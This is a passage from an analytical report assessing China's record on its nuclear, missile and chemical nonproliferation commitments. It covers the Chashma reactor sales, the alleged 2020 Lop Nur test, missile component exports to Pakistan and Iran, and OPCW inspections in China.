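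President Clinton certified in January 1998 that China met the conditions for American reactor sales. His administration had told Congress that it had "no direct evidence" of transfers to Pakistan's unsafeguarded programme since the pledge. But the administration and American industry both wanted the reactor deal, which gave it a motive to certify China. A few months later, the press reported that American officials had told Beijing about Chinese companies trying to sell equipment to the nuclear programmes of Iran and Pakistan, and that Beijing had taken steps to halt the sales. This report is more persuasive than the certification because it concerns a specific act.

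American agencies continued to report "contacts" between Chinese entities and Pakistan's weapons programme. In 2003 the CIA said only that it could not rule them out. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified in 2004 that Chinese entities remained involved and that "in some cases" the Chinese government did not know, which implied that in others it did. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a China-based company for "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities", but did not accuse the Chinese government in its notice.

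According to the Congressional Research Service, official American sources now indicate that China's government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear transfers. Washington has every reason to report such transfers if it sees them, so this is good evidence that the government largely kept its side of the pledge, with the furnace as the main doubt. Its control over companies is much less certain. (Chinese firms also sold missile technology to Pakistan, under a different set of promises.)

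### The Chashma reactors

China's open nuclear trade with Pakistan has continued throughout, mostly at Chashma in Punjab. The dispute is about which safeguards a buyer must accept. The NPT requires them on the supplied plant and its nuclear material. The NSG's stricter rule, known as full-scope safeguards, bars suppliers from selling a reactor to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA can inspect all of that country's nuclear facilities. Pakistan does not qualify because it keeps its weapons sites closed to inspectors.

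China was free to sell Pakistan the first reactor. When an American diplomat objected in January 1992, the foreign ministry's nuclear expert, Wu Chengjiang, answered that the IAEA would inspect the plant and that the NPT did not require full-scope safeguards. He was right about the treaty, and China was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

China used a gap in the NSG's rules to sell Pakistan a second reactor. It signed the contract for Chashma 2 on 5 May 2004, while its application to join the group was pending. The ban did not cover the contract because the rules exempt agreements that a member made before joining. The United States still supported China's entry. Wolf (2004), the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, told Congress that China ought to be inside the group, facing the main export control issues "head-on". The sale was hard to reconcile with a principle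 that China and the other NPT members adopted at their 1995 conference, that new nuclear supply deals should require full-scope safeguards. The principle was a political commitment and had no exemption for NSG applicants.

Units 3 and 4 are harder for China to defend. The two governments agreed on them in 2008, and Kan reported that Chinese companies signed the construction contract in June 2010. A later edition of the same report, the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, dates the formal agreement for unit 3 to February 2013. Either date is years after China joined the NSG. In September 2010, China's foreign ministry said that both reactors were "based on" an agreement the two countries signed in 2003.

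The text partly supports this argument, because the NSG exemption refers to "agreements" as well as contracts. But the two governments do not seem to have published the 2003 agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether it named these reactors. If it only promised cooperation in general terms, China's reading would let any new member keep selling indefinitely under an old framework. The Obama administration said the group would have to grant an exemption for the reactors and decided to vote against one.

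China and Pakistan could fairly compare their case to India's. India also keeps its weapons sites closed to inspectors, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) granted it an exemption in 2008. The reactors China supplied to Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, and no public evidence shows that Pakistan has diverted material from them to weapons. But the United States asked the other NSG members to approve India's exemption, while China supplied Pakistan without asking for one.

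Chashma 5 is the hardest reactor to justify under the 2003 agreement. CNNC and Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed a cooperation agreement for it in November 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*, and a $4.8 billion deal followed in June 2023. It will be a Hualong One, a much larger type that China had not yet developed in 2003. China has already built two Hualong Ones at Karachi, which started supplying the grid in 2021 and 2022. The United States holds that only Chashma 1 and 2 fit China's NSG commitments. On the published facts, that is the better reading, and for unit 5 it is hard to see a reasonable alternative. China has broken a political commitment with unit 5, but it has not violated the NPT.

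Work on the reactor is well under way. The first concrete was poured on 30 December 2024, four days after Pakistan's regulator issued the licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*. CNNC is providing 85% of the estimated $3.7 billion cost, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*. In March 2026 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which includes the United States, unanimously approved a safeguards agreement for the plant, The Express Tribune's *IAEA approves Chashma safeguards deal* (2026) reported. Pakistan's foreign ministry presented the vote as a sign of international confidence. The vote allows inspectors into unit 5, which even opponents of the sale would want, but it does not waive the NSG's rule. The target for operation is 2030, according to Profit's *IAEA approves safeguards agreement for Pakistan’s Chashma-5 nuclear unit*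 (2026). The NSG is unlikely to object formally before then, because it decides by consensus and China has a vote.

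## The nuclear test moratorium and the alleged 2020 test

The United States says China carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western region of Xinjiang, but China denies it. This differs from the dispute over Chashma, where governments agree on what China built but disagree about which rules applied.

China had conducted 45 nuclear tests by 1996, when it declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). China could end the moratorium, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it, as a CTBT signatory, not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Russia and the United States have the same obligation, as Rusten notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026).

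### The meaning of "zero yield"

The CTBT bans every "nuclear explosion" but does not define the term, as the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) points out. During the negotiations, the United States proposed allowing experiments that released no more energy than four pounds of TNT, while Russia and France wanted to allow tests of 10 to 200 tons. In 1995 the United States dropped its proposal and pressed for a ban with no threshold.

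The United States reads the treaty as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however little energy it releases, a standard known as zero yield. In such a reaction, neutrons from each splitting atom split enough others to keep the process going. This reading allows experiments in which the reaction dies out, and the United States conducts them with small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada. Rusten says the treaty's negotiators all agreed on this reading, but she cites State Department fact sheets as evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that no agreed definition exists and that the line between permitted and banned experiments is technically hard to draw.

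China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Shen Jian, says his country has "never" done anything that violates the treaty, which leaves open how China interprets it. That interpretation could matter for very small experiments, but it hardly affects the 2020 allegation, because the American estimate for that event starts at 10 tons, about 5,000 times the four pounds that Washington once wanted to exempt. If China set off a nuclear explosion of that size, it broke its moratorium under any reasonable interpretation.

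### The American accusation

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the charge in Geneva on 6 February 2026. According to the official text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno 2026), he said China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests" and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he named only one date. He also said the Chinese military had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means firing a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The Arms Control Association called this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

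DiNanno used the allegation to explain President Trump's October 2025 order to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was fabricating "pretexts for its own resumption of nuclear tests". The administration had a motive to find Chinese tests, which is a good reason to examine its evidence closely.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, supplied some of that evidence on 17 February. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's ten tests between 1990 and 1996. Each whole step on the scale means a tenfold change in ground motion, so the 2020 signal was more than a hundred times weaker than the smallest of those tests.

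Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Six days later, in Geneva, he more cautiously called it a "probable explosion". He added that the signal pointed to a single blast, whereas miners usually fire many charges in quick succession.

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. They also cannot support DiNanno's claim that the Chinese military hid its tests because it "recognized" that they broke test ban commitments. Those parts of the charge must rest on other intelligence or on inference. When NPR asked Yeaw whether the United States had anything beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer.

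### What outside experts found

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations. On the day of the accusation, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", according to Hansler and Atwood's *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. After Yeaw gave the exact time, the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had picked up two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The two statements are compatible because the network registers many events too small to identify. It can recognise a nuclear explosion of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that.

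The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and Rusten places both more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. Location estimates for such weak events can be very inaccurate, so the distance does not clear China, but it weakens Yeaw's claim that the signal came from Lop Nur. Yeaw also described a single explosion, which leaves the second event unexplained.

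NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found the 09:18 signal. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake involves sideways slip and usually produces stronger shear waves. Here the compressional waves were stronger, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when the data come mainly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its finding is not fully independent support for the American claim, because both relied on much the same kind of data.

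Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They called the result inconclusive because China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or underground without leaving visible traces.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, looked for seismic events in the region from 21 to 23 June by comparing the CTBTO network's data with the recorded signals of earlier events. The method, which finds events that routine processing misses, found 30 over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most fell within a nine-hour stretch of the day, which suggested mining and other industrial work. Kitov did not single out the 09:18 signal, and no analyst had checked his automatic results.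 Still, the study makes a small event somewhere near Lop Nur that day less remarkable.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington accuses China of hiding. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 may have helped officials reinterpret the 2020 data. That would explain why the American wording became much firmer, though nobody in the government has confirmed it.

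### How much a cavity can hide

An explosion in tightly packed rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the pressure drops before it reaches the walls, so less energy goes into the ground, an effect called decoupling. In 1966 the United States fired a 380-ton device in a Mississippi salt cavity created by an earlier nuclear test. The strongest decoupling on record, also in salt, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The National Academies knew of only three nuclear explosions that had been even partly decoupled, so estimates for other kinds of rock are based on little data.

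Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as built into a salt lake and so well suited to decoupling. But according to the Arms Control Association, China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock, for which the National Academies put the decoupling factor at 20 to 40. A tunnel muffles an explosion less than a round cavity does, and Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in tunnel-like spaces. The table shows how large a 300-ton test would appear at each of these factors, and what actual yield the 10-ton signal would imply.

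| Where the device is fired | Muffling factor | Apparent yield of a 300-ton test | True yield behind a 10-ton signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in hard rock | None | 300 tons | 10 tons |
| Tunnel | 5–10 | 30–60 tons | 50–100 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20–40 | 7.5–15 tons | 200–400 tons |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | About 4 tons | 700 tons |

Yeaw estimated the yield at 10 tons if the explosion was nuclear, or five tons if it was conventional. AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this assumed a blast "fully coupled in hard rock". New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* explains that the figure would not hold for a larger, decoupled explosion. The signal is therefore consistent with the hundreds of tons DiNanno mentioned, if China built a cavity that muffled the blast well, but also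 with five tons of conventional explosive or a small earthquake. The claim of decoupling makes the charge harder to disprove, because a muffled nuclear test and a non-nuclear event could both produce a faint signal.

A 300-ton test falls below the CTBTO's 500-ton threshold even without muffling. China would still have had a reason to muffle one, since researchers with records of earlier blasts at a known test site can detect much smaller explosions there, perhaps down to a few tons. But muffling would require excavating a large cavity. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and radioactive gas could still escape through cracks in hard rock.

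China could also have learned from small tests. Tests with yields under 100 tons can help check that a warhead will not go off by accident, and larger ones can help develop compact weapons. China has far less test data than the United States, which has conducted more than a thousand tests. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the American claim seriously, partly because China has dug at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur and expanded its facilities there. This construction could also be for permitted experiments or for preparing to test if other countries do.

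### Why nobody can inspect

The CTBT's drafters expected disputes about small explosions. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the drafters had designed the monitoring network to work alongside confidence-building measures, formal consultations and on-site inspections (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). Any party to the treaty could request an inspection, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. Inspectors could then look for a cavity and radioactive traces.

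None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine have not ratified. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China and its accuser, the United States, therefore both help to protect China from an inspection by not ratifying. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty and said it was not pursuing ratification. Even if both countries ratified, the treaty would still need seven more ratifications to enter into force.

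China and the United States could voluntarily agree to checks at their test sites. Rusten proposes installing neutron detectors, which could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining reaction, and notes that a head of the American nuclear weapons agency publicly proposed such an approach in 2023. Yeaw says that in past talks China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site. China's published denials about Lop Nur don't include an offer of inspection like the one it made over the Yinhe. Inspectors would also learn less from a visit now than they would have in 2020, because some radioactive traces fade quickly.

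On present evidence, the alleged 2020 test is plausible but disputed, and the finding that it was nuclear rests on the word of the United States, which made the accusation. China's record on larger tests is much better. The CTBTO's network detected all six North Korean tests, and nobody has publicly identified a Chinese explosion of that size since 1996. China has kept that part of its testing moratorium for 30 years, even though it had more to gain from further testing than the United States or Russia did.

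### Arsenal growth and Article VI of the NPT

American officials usually raise the alleged test together with the growth of China's arsenal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. No treaty caps China's warheads. The nearest legal limit is Article VI of the NPT, which binds every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice interpreted the article as a duty to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

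Article VI of the NPT is about negotiating, so adding warheads does not by itself breach it, though refusing to negotiate comes closer. In April 2026, Yeaw (2026) said in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* that China's expansion "could be interpreted" as an attempt to drive an arms race, and that Article VI obliges all nuclear-weapon states to engage in good faith. He did not say that China had violated the article, but in the same speech he accused Iran of a "flagrant violation" of Article III, so the milder wording on China was probably deliberate.

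China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Shen called it "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to expect China to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that on the day of Yeaw's speech, China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said his country had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks Washington had proposed. He saw them as a way for the United States to shift responsibility for disarmament to others. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, doubts that this is the real reason, since a country with fewer weapons ought to welcome limits on its rivals.

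China is right that the American and Russian stockpiles are still several times larger than its own. That difference can justify asking for deeper American and Russian cuts, but Article VI has no exemption for smaller arsenals, and China is tripling its arsenal while declining to talk. The United States is in a weak position to criticize China on this because it let its last nuclear treaty with Russia expire in February 2026. China and Russia both urged it to consider Moscow's offer to keep that treaty's limits for another year.

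The Review Conference settled none of this and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of disputes over Iran. Before it opened, Mukhatzhanova and Alvira were certain that the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. China's compliance with Article VI is disputed, and the complaint about unfinished disarmament also applies to the treaty's other four nuclear-weapon states.

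## Missile exports and the pledges to stop them

The NPT restricts China's nuclear exports, but no treaty restricts its missile exports. China's promises on missiles are political commitments, most of them made to the United States in exchange for relief from sanctions. These commitments refer to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose guidelines China has pledged to observe although it is not a member.

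### The 300-kilometre threshold

The United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and 35 countries now belong. Members restrict exports of missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres and a payload of at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. These missiles and their largest parts, such as rocket stages, fall into Category I, and members normally refuse to export them. Category II includes smaller components, propellants and test equipment, which members may sell after checking how the buyer will use them.

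The State Department notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime has no provisions for verification, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, China's missile sales violated its own pledges and American laws but did not violate any treaty.

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so the same missile can be within the limit with one warhead and over it with another. Reference works usually list China's M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms about 280 kilometres, just within the limit. With a 500-kilogram warhead, it could fly more than 300 kilometres. In the early 1990s, China and the United States disagreed over whether the limit applied to the M-11.

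### Sanctions, pledges and waivers

In June 1991 the Chinese ambassador acknowledged that China had sold Pakistan a short-range missile. He believed it was the one Americans called the M-11 and said it did not exceed the MTCR's guidelines, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chinese have sold the M-11 short-range missile to Pakistan* (1991). The department replied that the M-11 did exceed them. Washington had already restricted exports of satellites and missile-related computers to China because Chinese entities had sent M-11 components to Pakistan.

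In February 1992 China promised to act in accordance with the MTCR, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month. But Yuan (2002) points out in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* that the promise covered only the original 1987 guidelines. In 1993 MTCR members adopted a stricter version, with a presumption against exporting any missile that could deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2002) still found it unclear whether China had accepted the change. China had also not conceded that the M-11 exceeded the limit.

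In late 1992 Pakistan received another Chinese shipment, and American officials argued about its contents until August 1993. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*, the Clinton administration determined that China had sent M-11 equipment and technology, but not necessarily complete missiles. A finding that China had sent complete missiles would have triggered heavier penalties under American law, and American satellite makers already stood to lose business.

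The new sanctions applied to Pakistan's defence ministry and ten Chinese organisations. The ten included China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry and its national space agency, according to the Wisconsin Project, so Beijing could not plausibly blame a rogue exporter, as it later did over the ring magnets. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the American official who announced the sanctions said both countries had denied breaking the guidelines but refused to give any information about the deal.

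Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu said China's 1992 promise was "predicated on U.S. removal of its sanctions" and that China had to reconsider it because the sanctions were back, according to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education (1993). He also complained about the American decision to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. His argument about sanctions is weak, because Washington reimposed them in response to an alleged breach. His complaint about Taiwan is stronger, because President George H. W. Bush approved the sale in September 1992, before the disputed shipment. But Liu named the lifting of sanctions, not restraint over Taiwan, as the condition of the promise.

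In 1999 American intelligence agencies publicly concluded that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. If those missiles arrived after February 1992, China broke its promise under the American interpretation of the threshold but not under its own.

In a joint statement with the United States in October 1994, China agreed not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms 300 kilometres, a definition that now covered the M-11 regardless of its warhead. In return, the United States lifted the 1993 sanctions. The statement was less clear about parts and production technology. Jon Wolfsthal, writing for the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, warned that China could resume selling M-11 components to Pakistan if it disliked American actions on Taiwan.

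President Clinton then tried to bring China into the regime by offering to let Chinese rockets launch more American satellites. These launches were valuable business, and Yuan counts 20 waivers for them since 1989. China did not join, and Congress put conditions on any future Chinese membership.

China made its broadest promise in November 2000, when it undertook not to help any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles "that can be used to deliver nuclear weapons", defined as those above the MTCR's threshold. The words "in any way" covered parts and technology, but the promise did not mention cruise missiles. China also promised to publish "at an early date" a comprehensive list of missile-related goods that would need an export licence. In exchange, the United States waived sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran and resumed some commercial space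 dealings, according to the American statement carried by Outlook India. The United States still imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients.

On 1 September 2001, less than a year later, the United States sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for allegedly sending missile components to Pakistan. China had still not published its list. It did so in August 2002, along with regulations that required exporters to obtain licences. The list closely followed the MTCR's own, and the regulations also covered unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for a missile programme. This was real implementation, though it came 21 months after the promise.

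China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The members decide by consensus, and at their meeting in Seoul that October they could not agree to admit China because some doubted that it was enforcing its new controls. China is still not a member, so it has no vote on the rules it has promised to follow.

### From complete missiles to components

In the 1980s the Chinese state sold whole weapons, including intermediate-range ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia and Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. Yuan found that by 2001 Chinese sales had mostly shifted to components and dual-use technology, and that far fewer countries were buying. In the late 1990s China also halted deliveries of C-802 anti-ship missiles to Iran, although its MTCR pledges did not require it to, because the C-802's range is well under 300 kilometres.

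The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that, according to official American reports, China's government is no longer directly involved in transferring complete missile systems. This suggests that China has largely kept the central part of its 1994 promise on missiles, as it appears to have done with its promise on nuclear transfers. The main doubt concerns Saudi Arabia, which according to press reports bought newer Chinese ballistic missiles in 2007 with quiet American consent.

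Component sales have continued, and some of the alleged sellers belong to the state. In 2022 the United States imposed missile sanctions on units of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, the state-owned groups that build China's own missiles, and on Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms exporter. The State Department did not say in its public report what they had sold or to whom.

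### The case of Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a trader from the port city of Dalian. In 2014 American prosecutors indicted him, alleging that he used front companies to sell missile-related goods to Iran and moved the payments through American banks. Li has not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

In April 2019 the State Department called Li the most important overseas supplier to Iran's missile programme and said his goods had helped Iran build more accurate missiles with longer ranges. By then the United States had sanctioned him repeatedly over more than a decade and was offering $5 million for information about him. The department said the Chinese government had not acted to end his sales and had been unwilling to help bring him to trial.

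There are three main explanations for how Li stayed in business: Chinese officials could not stop him, chose not to, or directed his sales.

Weak enforcement plausibly explains many smaller cases. Dual-use goods are hard to police, and Yuan described companies that dodged or openly defied China's new export rules. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that replacement companies appear faster than the United States can sanction the old ones. In Business Standard's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions*, he says the dozens of firms Washington named in August 2026 are among "tens of thousands". Chinese regulators presumably face the same problem. But Chinese officials did not have to find Li, a known individual whom Washington had named many times.

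Tolerance fits Li's case better, because it requires only that officials knew of the sales and let them continue. Vann Van Diepen, a former senior State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not put enough effort into stopping such sales, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". Yuan suggests China has a motive, since lax enforcement gives it something to trade for American concessions on Taiwan and missile defence. Iranian buyers have also worked fairly openly in Beijing. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Missile & Military Supply Network* reproduces an American notice accusing Iran's defence attaché there of coordinating purchases for military customers. His presence doesn't prove that Chinese officials approved any particular sale, since many attachés buy equipment as part of their work.

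No public evidence shows that the Chinese government told Li what to sell. Government direction explains the M-11 deals, in which a ministry took part, much better than it explains Li's sales. It may also explain some of the conduct behind the 2022 sanctions, because it is hard to believe that China's main missile builders could export missile technology without anyone in government knowing. But the United States has published too few details to establish that it does.

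### Pakistan and Iran since 2023

The United States sanctioned Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile programme in October 2023, April 2024 and September 2024. The September 2024 sanctions involved equipment for testing large-diameter rocket motors, which longer-range missiles use.

China faces more accusations about Iran. In January 2025 intelligence sources told the Financial Times that two Iranian ships, the Golbon and the Jairan, were loading missile fuel ingredients off Shanghai. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Iran's Rocket Fuel Supply Chain* (2025) puts the suspected cargo at about 60 containers of Chinese-made sodium perchlorate. Manufacturers use it to make ammonium perchlorate, the oxidiser in many solid rocket fuels.

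The MTCR controls ammonium perchlorate, but the ships were reportedly carrying an ingredient for it. When the United States imposed sanctions over similar shipments in April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the shipments "violate the global agreements intended to prevent the proliferation of these technologies", according to The Jerusalem Post. That was an overstatement, because the MTCR is not binding. China's promise of November 2000 is a better basis for a complaint, because its ban on helping "in any way" also covers ingredients. The complaint would then depend on whether Chinese officials knew about the cargo, and they could hardly have missed the issue after the newspaper report.

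In April 2026 the State Department described entities in China as Iran's primary source for a range of missile-related equipment and technology. Iran also has suppliers in other countries. In *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* (2026), the U.S. Treasury Department accused a Turkish company of making hundreds of shipments of cotton fibre that Iran can process into a propellant ingredient.

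The United States has sanctioned many more Chinese and Hong Kong companies since it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Straits Times' *US imposes sanctions on 13 individuals, entities tied to Iran weapons procurement* reports that the targets of the 29 September sanctions included a Beijing-based representative of Iran's defence ministry. The August round left out China's large banks. Sanctioning them would put far more pressure on Beijing but would also hurt the United States more, so Washington too has limited how far it will go to enforce the pledge.

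### The Compliance Report and China's answer

In its 2023 Compliance Report, the State Department found that China had "failed to adhere" to its November 2000 promise because entities in China kept supplying MTCR-controlled goods to missile programmes. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the department had reached the same finding a year earlier. The department said it had raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022 and that most remained unresolved.

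In the 2023 report, the department also announced that it would stop assessing this promise in future editions, for reasons it gave only in a classified annex. The absence of Chinese missile transfers from the 2024 and 2025 editions is therefore not a sign that Washington thinks China's conduct has improved. Other American reports have continued to accuse Chinese companies of supplying missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and North Korea.

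On the public evidence, China has only partly kept its November 2000 promise. It published the export list and passed the regulations, but Chinese companies continued to supply the same missile programmes. The evidence of these sales comes mostly from the United States and does not show that the Chinese government made them, so it would be too strong to say that China broke the promise.

China usually responds by criticising the sanctions rather than discussing the sales. In August 2026 foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposes unilateral sanctions that "have no basis in international law" and that the UN Security Council has not authorised. According to Xinhua's *China warns against unilateral sanctions after U.S. vows "economic asphyxiation" of Iran* (2026), he added that China always cooperates with Iran within international law. The legality of American sanctions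 can fairly be disputed, but a lawful sale can still break a political commitment.

The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that UN sanctions on Iran, reimposed in September 2025, oblige every member state to prevent the transfer of certain weapons and related goods. China and Russia deny that the sanctions validly came back into force. If the American view is right, some sales to Iran that would once have broken only a political promise would now also break international law.

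## Chemical and biological weapons, with and without inspectors

No inspectors check China's promises on missile exports or its compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which it joined in 1984. Inspectors do check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Both treaties have bound China since 1997, and both cover dual-use science, since a laboratory that studies a poison may be looking for an antidote or for a weapon. Comparing China's record under the two helps show how much inspectors add to what outsiders can know.

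### Declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections

The CWC bans making, holding, transferring and using chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, law enforcement or defence against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Because intentions are hard to inspect, the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely. States must also declare many chemical plants that make nothing on the lists.

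Each state that joins the treaty must declare any chemical weapons it holds and any factory that has made them since 1946. It must destroy the weapons and either destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. After that, inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's standing body, visit chemical plants to check the state's annual declarations. The OPCW (2025) reports 200 such visits worldwide in 2024, 137 of them to ordinary plants.

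A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may conceal unrelated secrets, but it can't refuse the visit. No member has requested one. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) explains that the department prefers to try diplomacy first. An accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, as the United States learned from the search of the Yinhe.

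### What China declared and what inspectors saw

In 1997 China declared a small offensive chemical weapons programme, which included facilities for making chemical warfare agents. According to NTI, China has since destroyed those facilities under verification. China does not appear to have declared a stockpile. The OPCW says eight states did, and China is not among the seven it names. The eighth asked for anonymity, and most experts believe it is South Korea.

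China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. (NTI's figure of more than 300 dates from 2013.) The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports that 508 of the inspections had been at civilian industrial facilities by the end of 2024, more than in any other country.

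China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed in 2023 that every inspection had confirmed China's compliance. Outsiders cannot check this directly because the OPCW keeps individual inspection reports confidential. But the OPCW does publicize serious problems when it finds them. For more than a decade it has described gaps in Syria's declarations, and it has made no comparable complaint about China.

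China's chemical industry receives few inspections for its size. In its declaration for 2022, China listed 1,390 plant sites large enough to inspect, about 28% of the world total. Chinese figures imply about 20 industry inspections a year between April 2023 and the end of 2024, roughly a tenth of the OPCW's worldwide total. This is partly because the treaty caps visits to the two least dangerous classes of plant at 20 a year for any one country. At that pace, inspectors would need about 70 years to visit every Chinese site once. Coverage is better than this suggests because inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals, but most Chinese plants can expect no visit for decades.

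Inspectors have also entered a Chinese military laboratory. The CWC allows each member one small facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals for protective research, and China's belongs to the army's Institute of Chemical Defence. The OPCW made a technical visit there in June 2019.

Two Chinese military laboratories analyse samples that inspectors collect for the OPCW. In a 2025 test of the ability to find traces of chemical agents in the body, both identified all four chemicals that the organisers had added and received the top grade (OPCW, 2025). One of them is part of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, to which the US Commerce Department restricted exports in December 2021 over its military use of biotechnology. A laboratory that is expert at detecting a poison also knows a good deal about making one, so the work for the OPCW is consistent with the US concern.

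### The weapons Japan left behind

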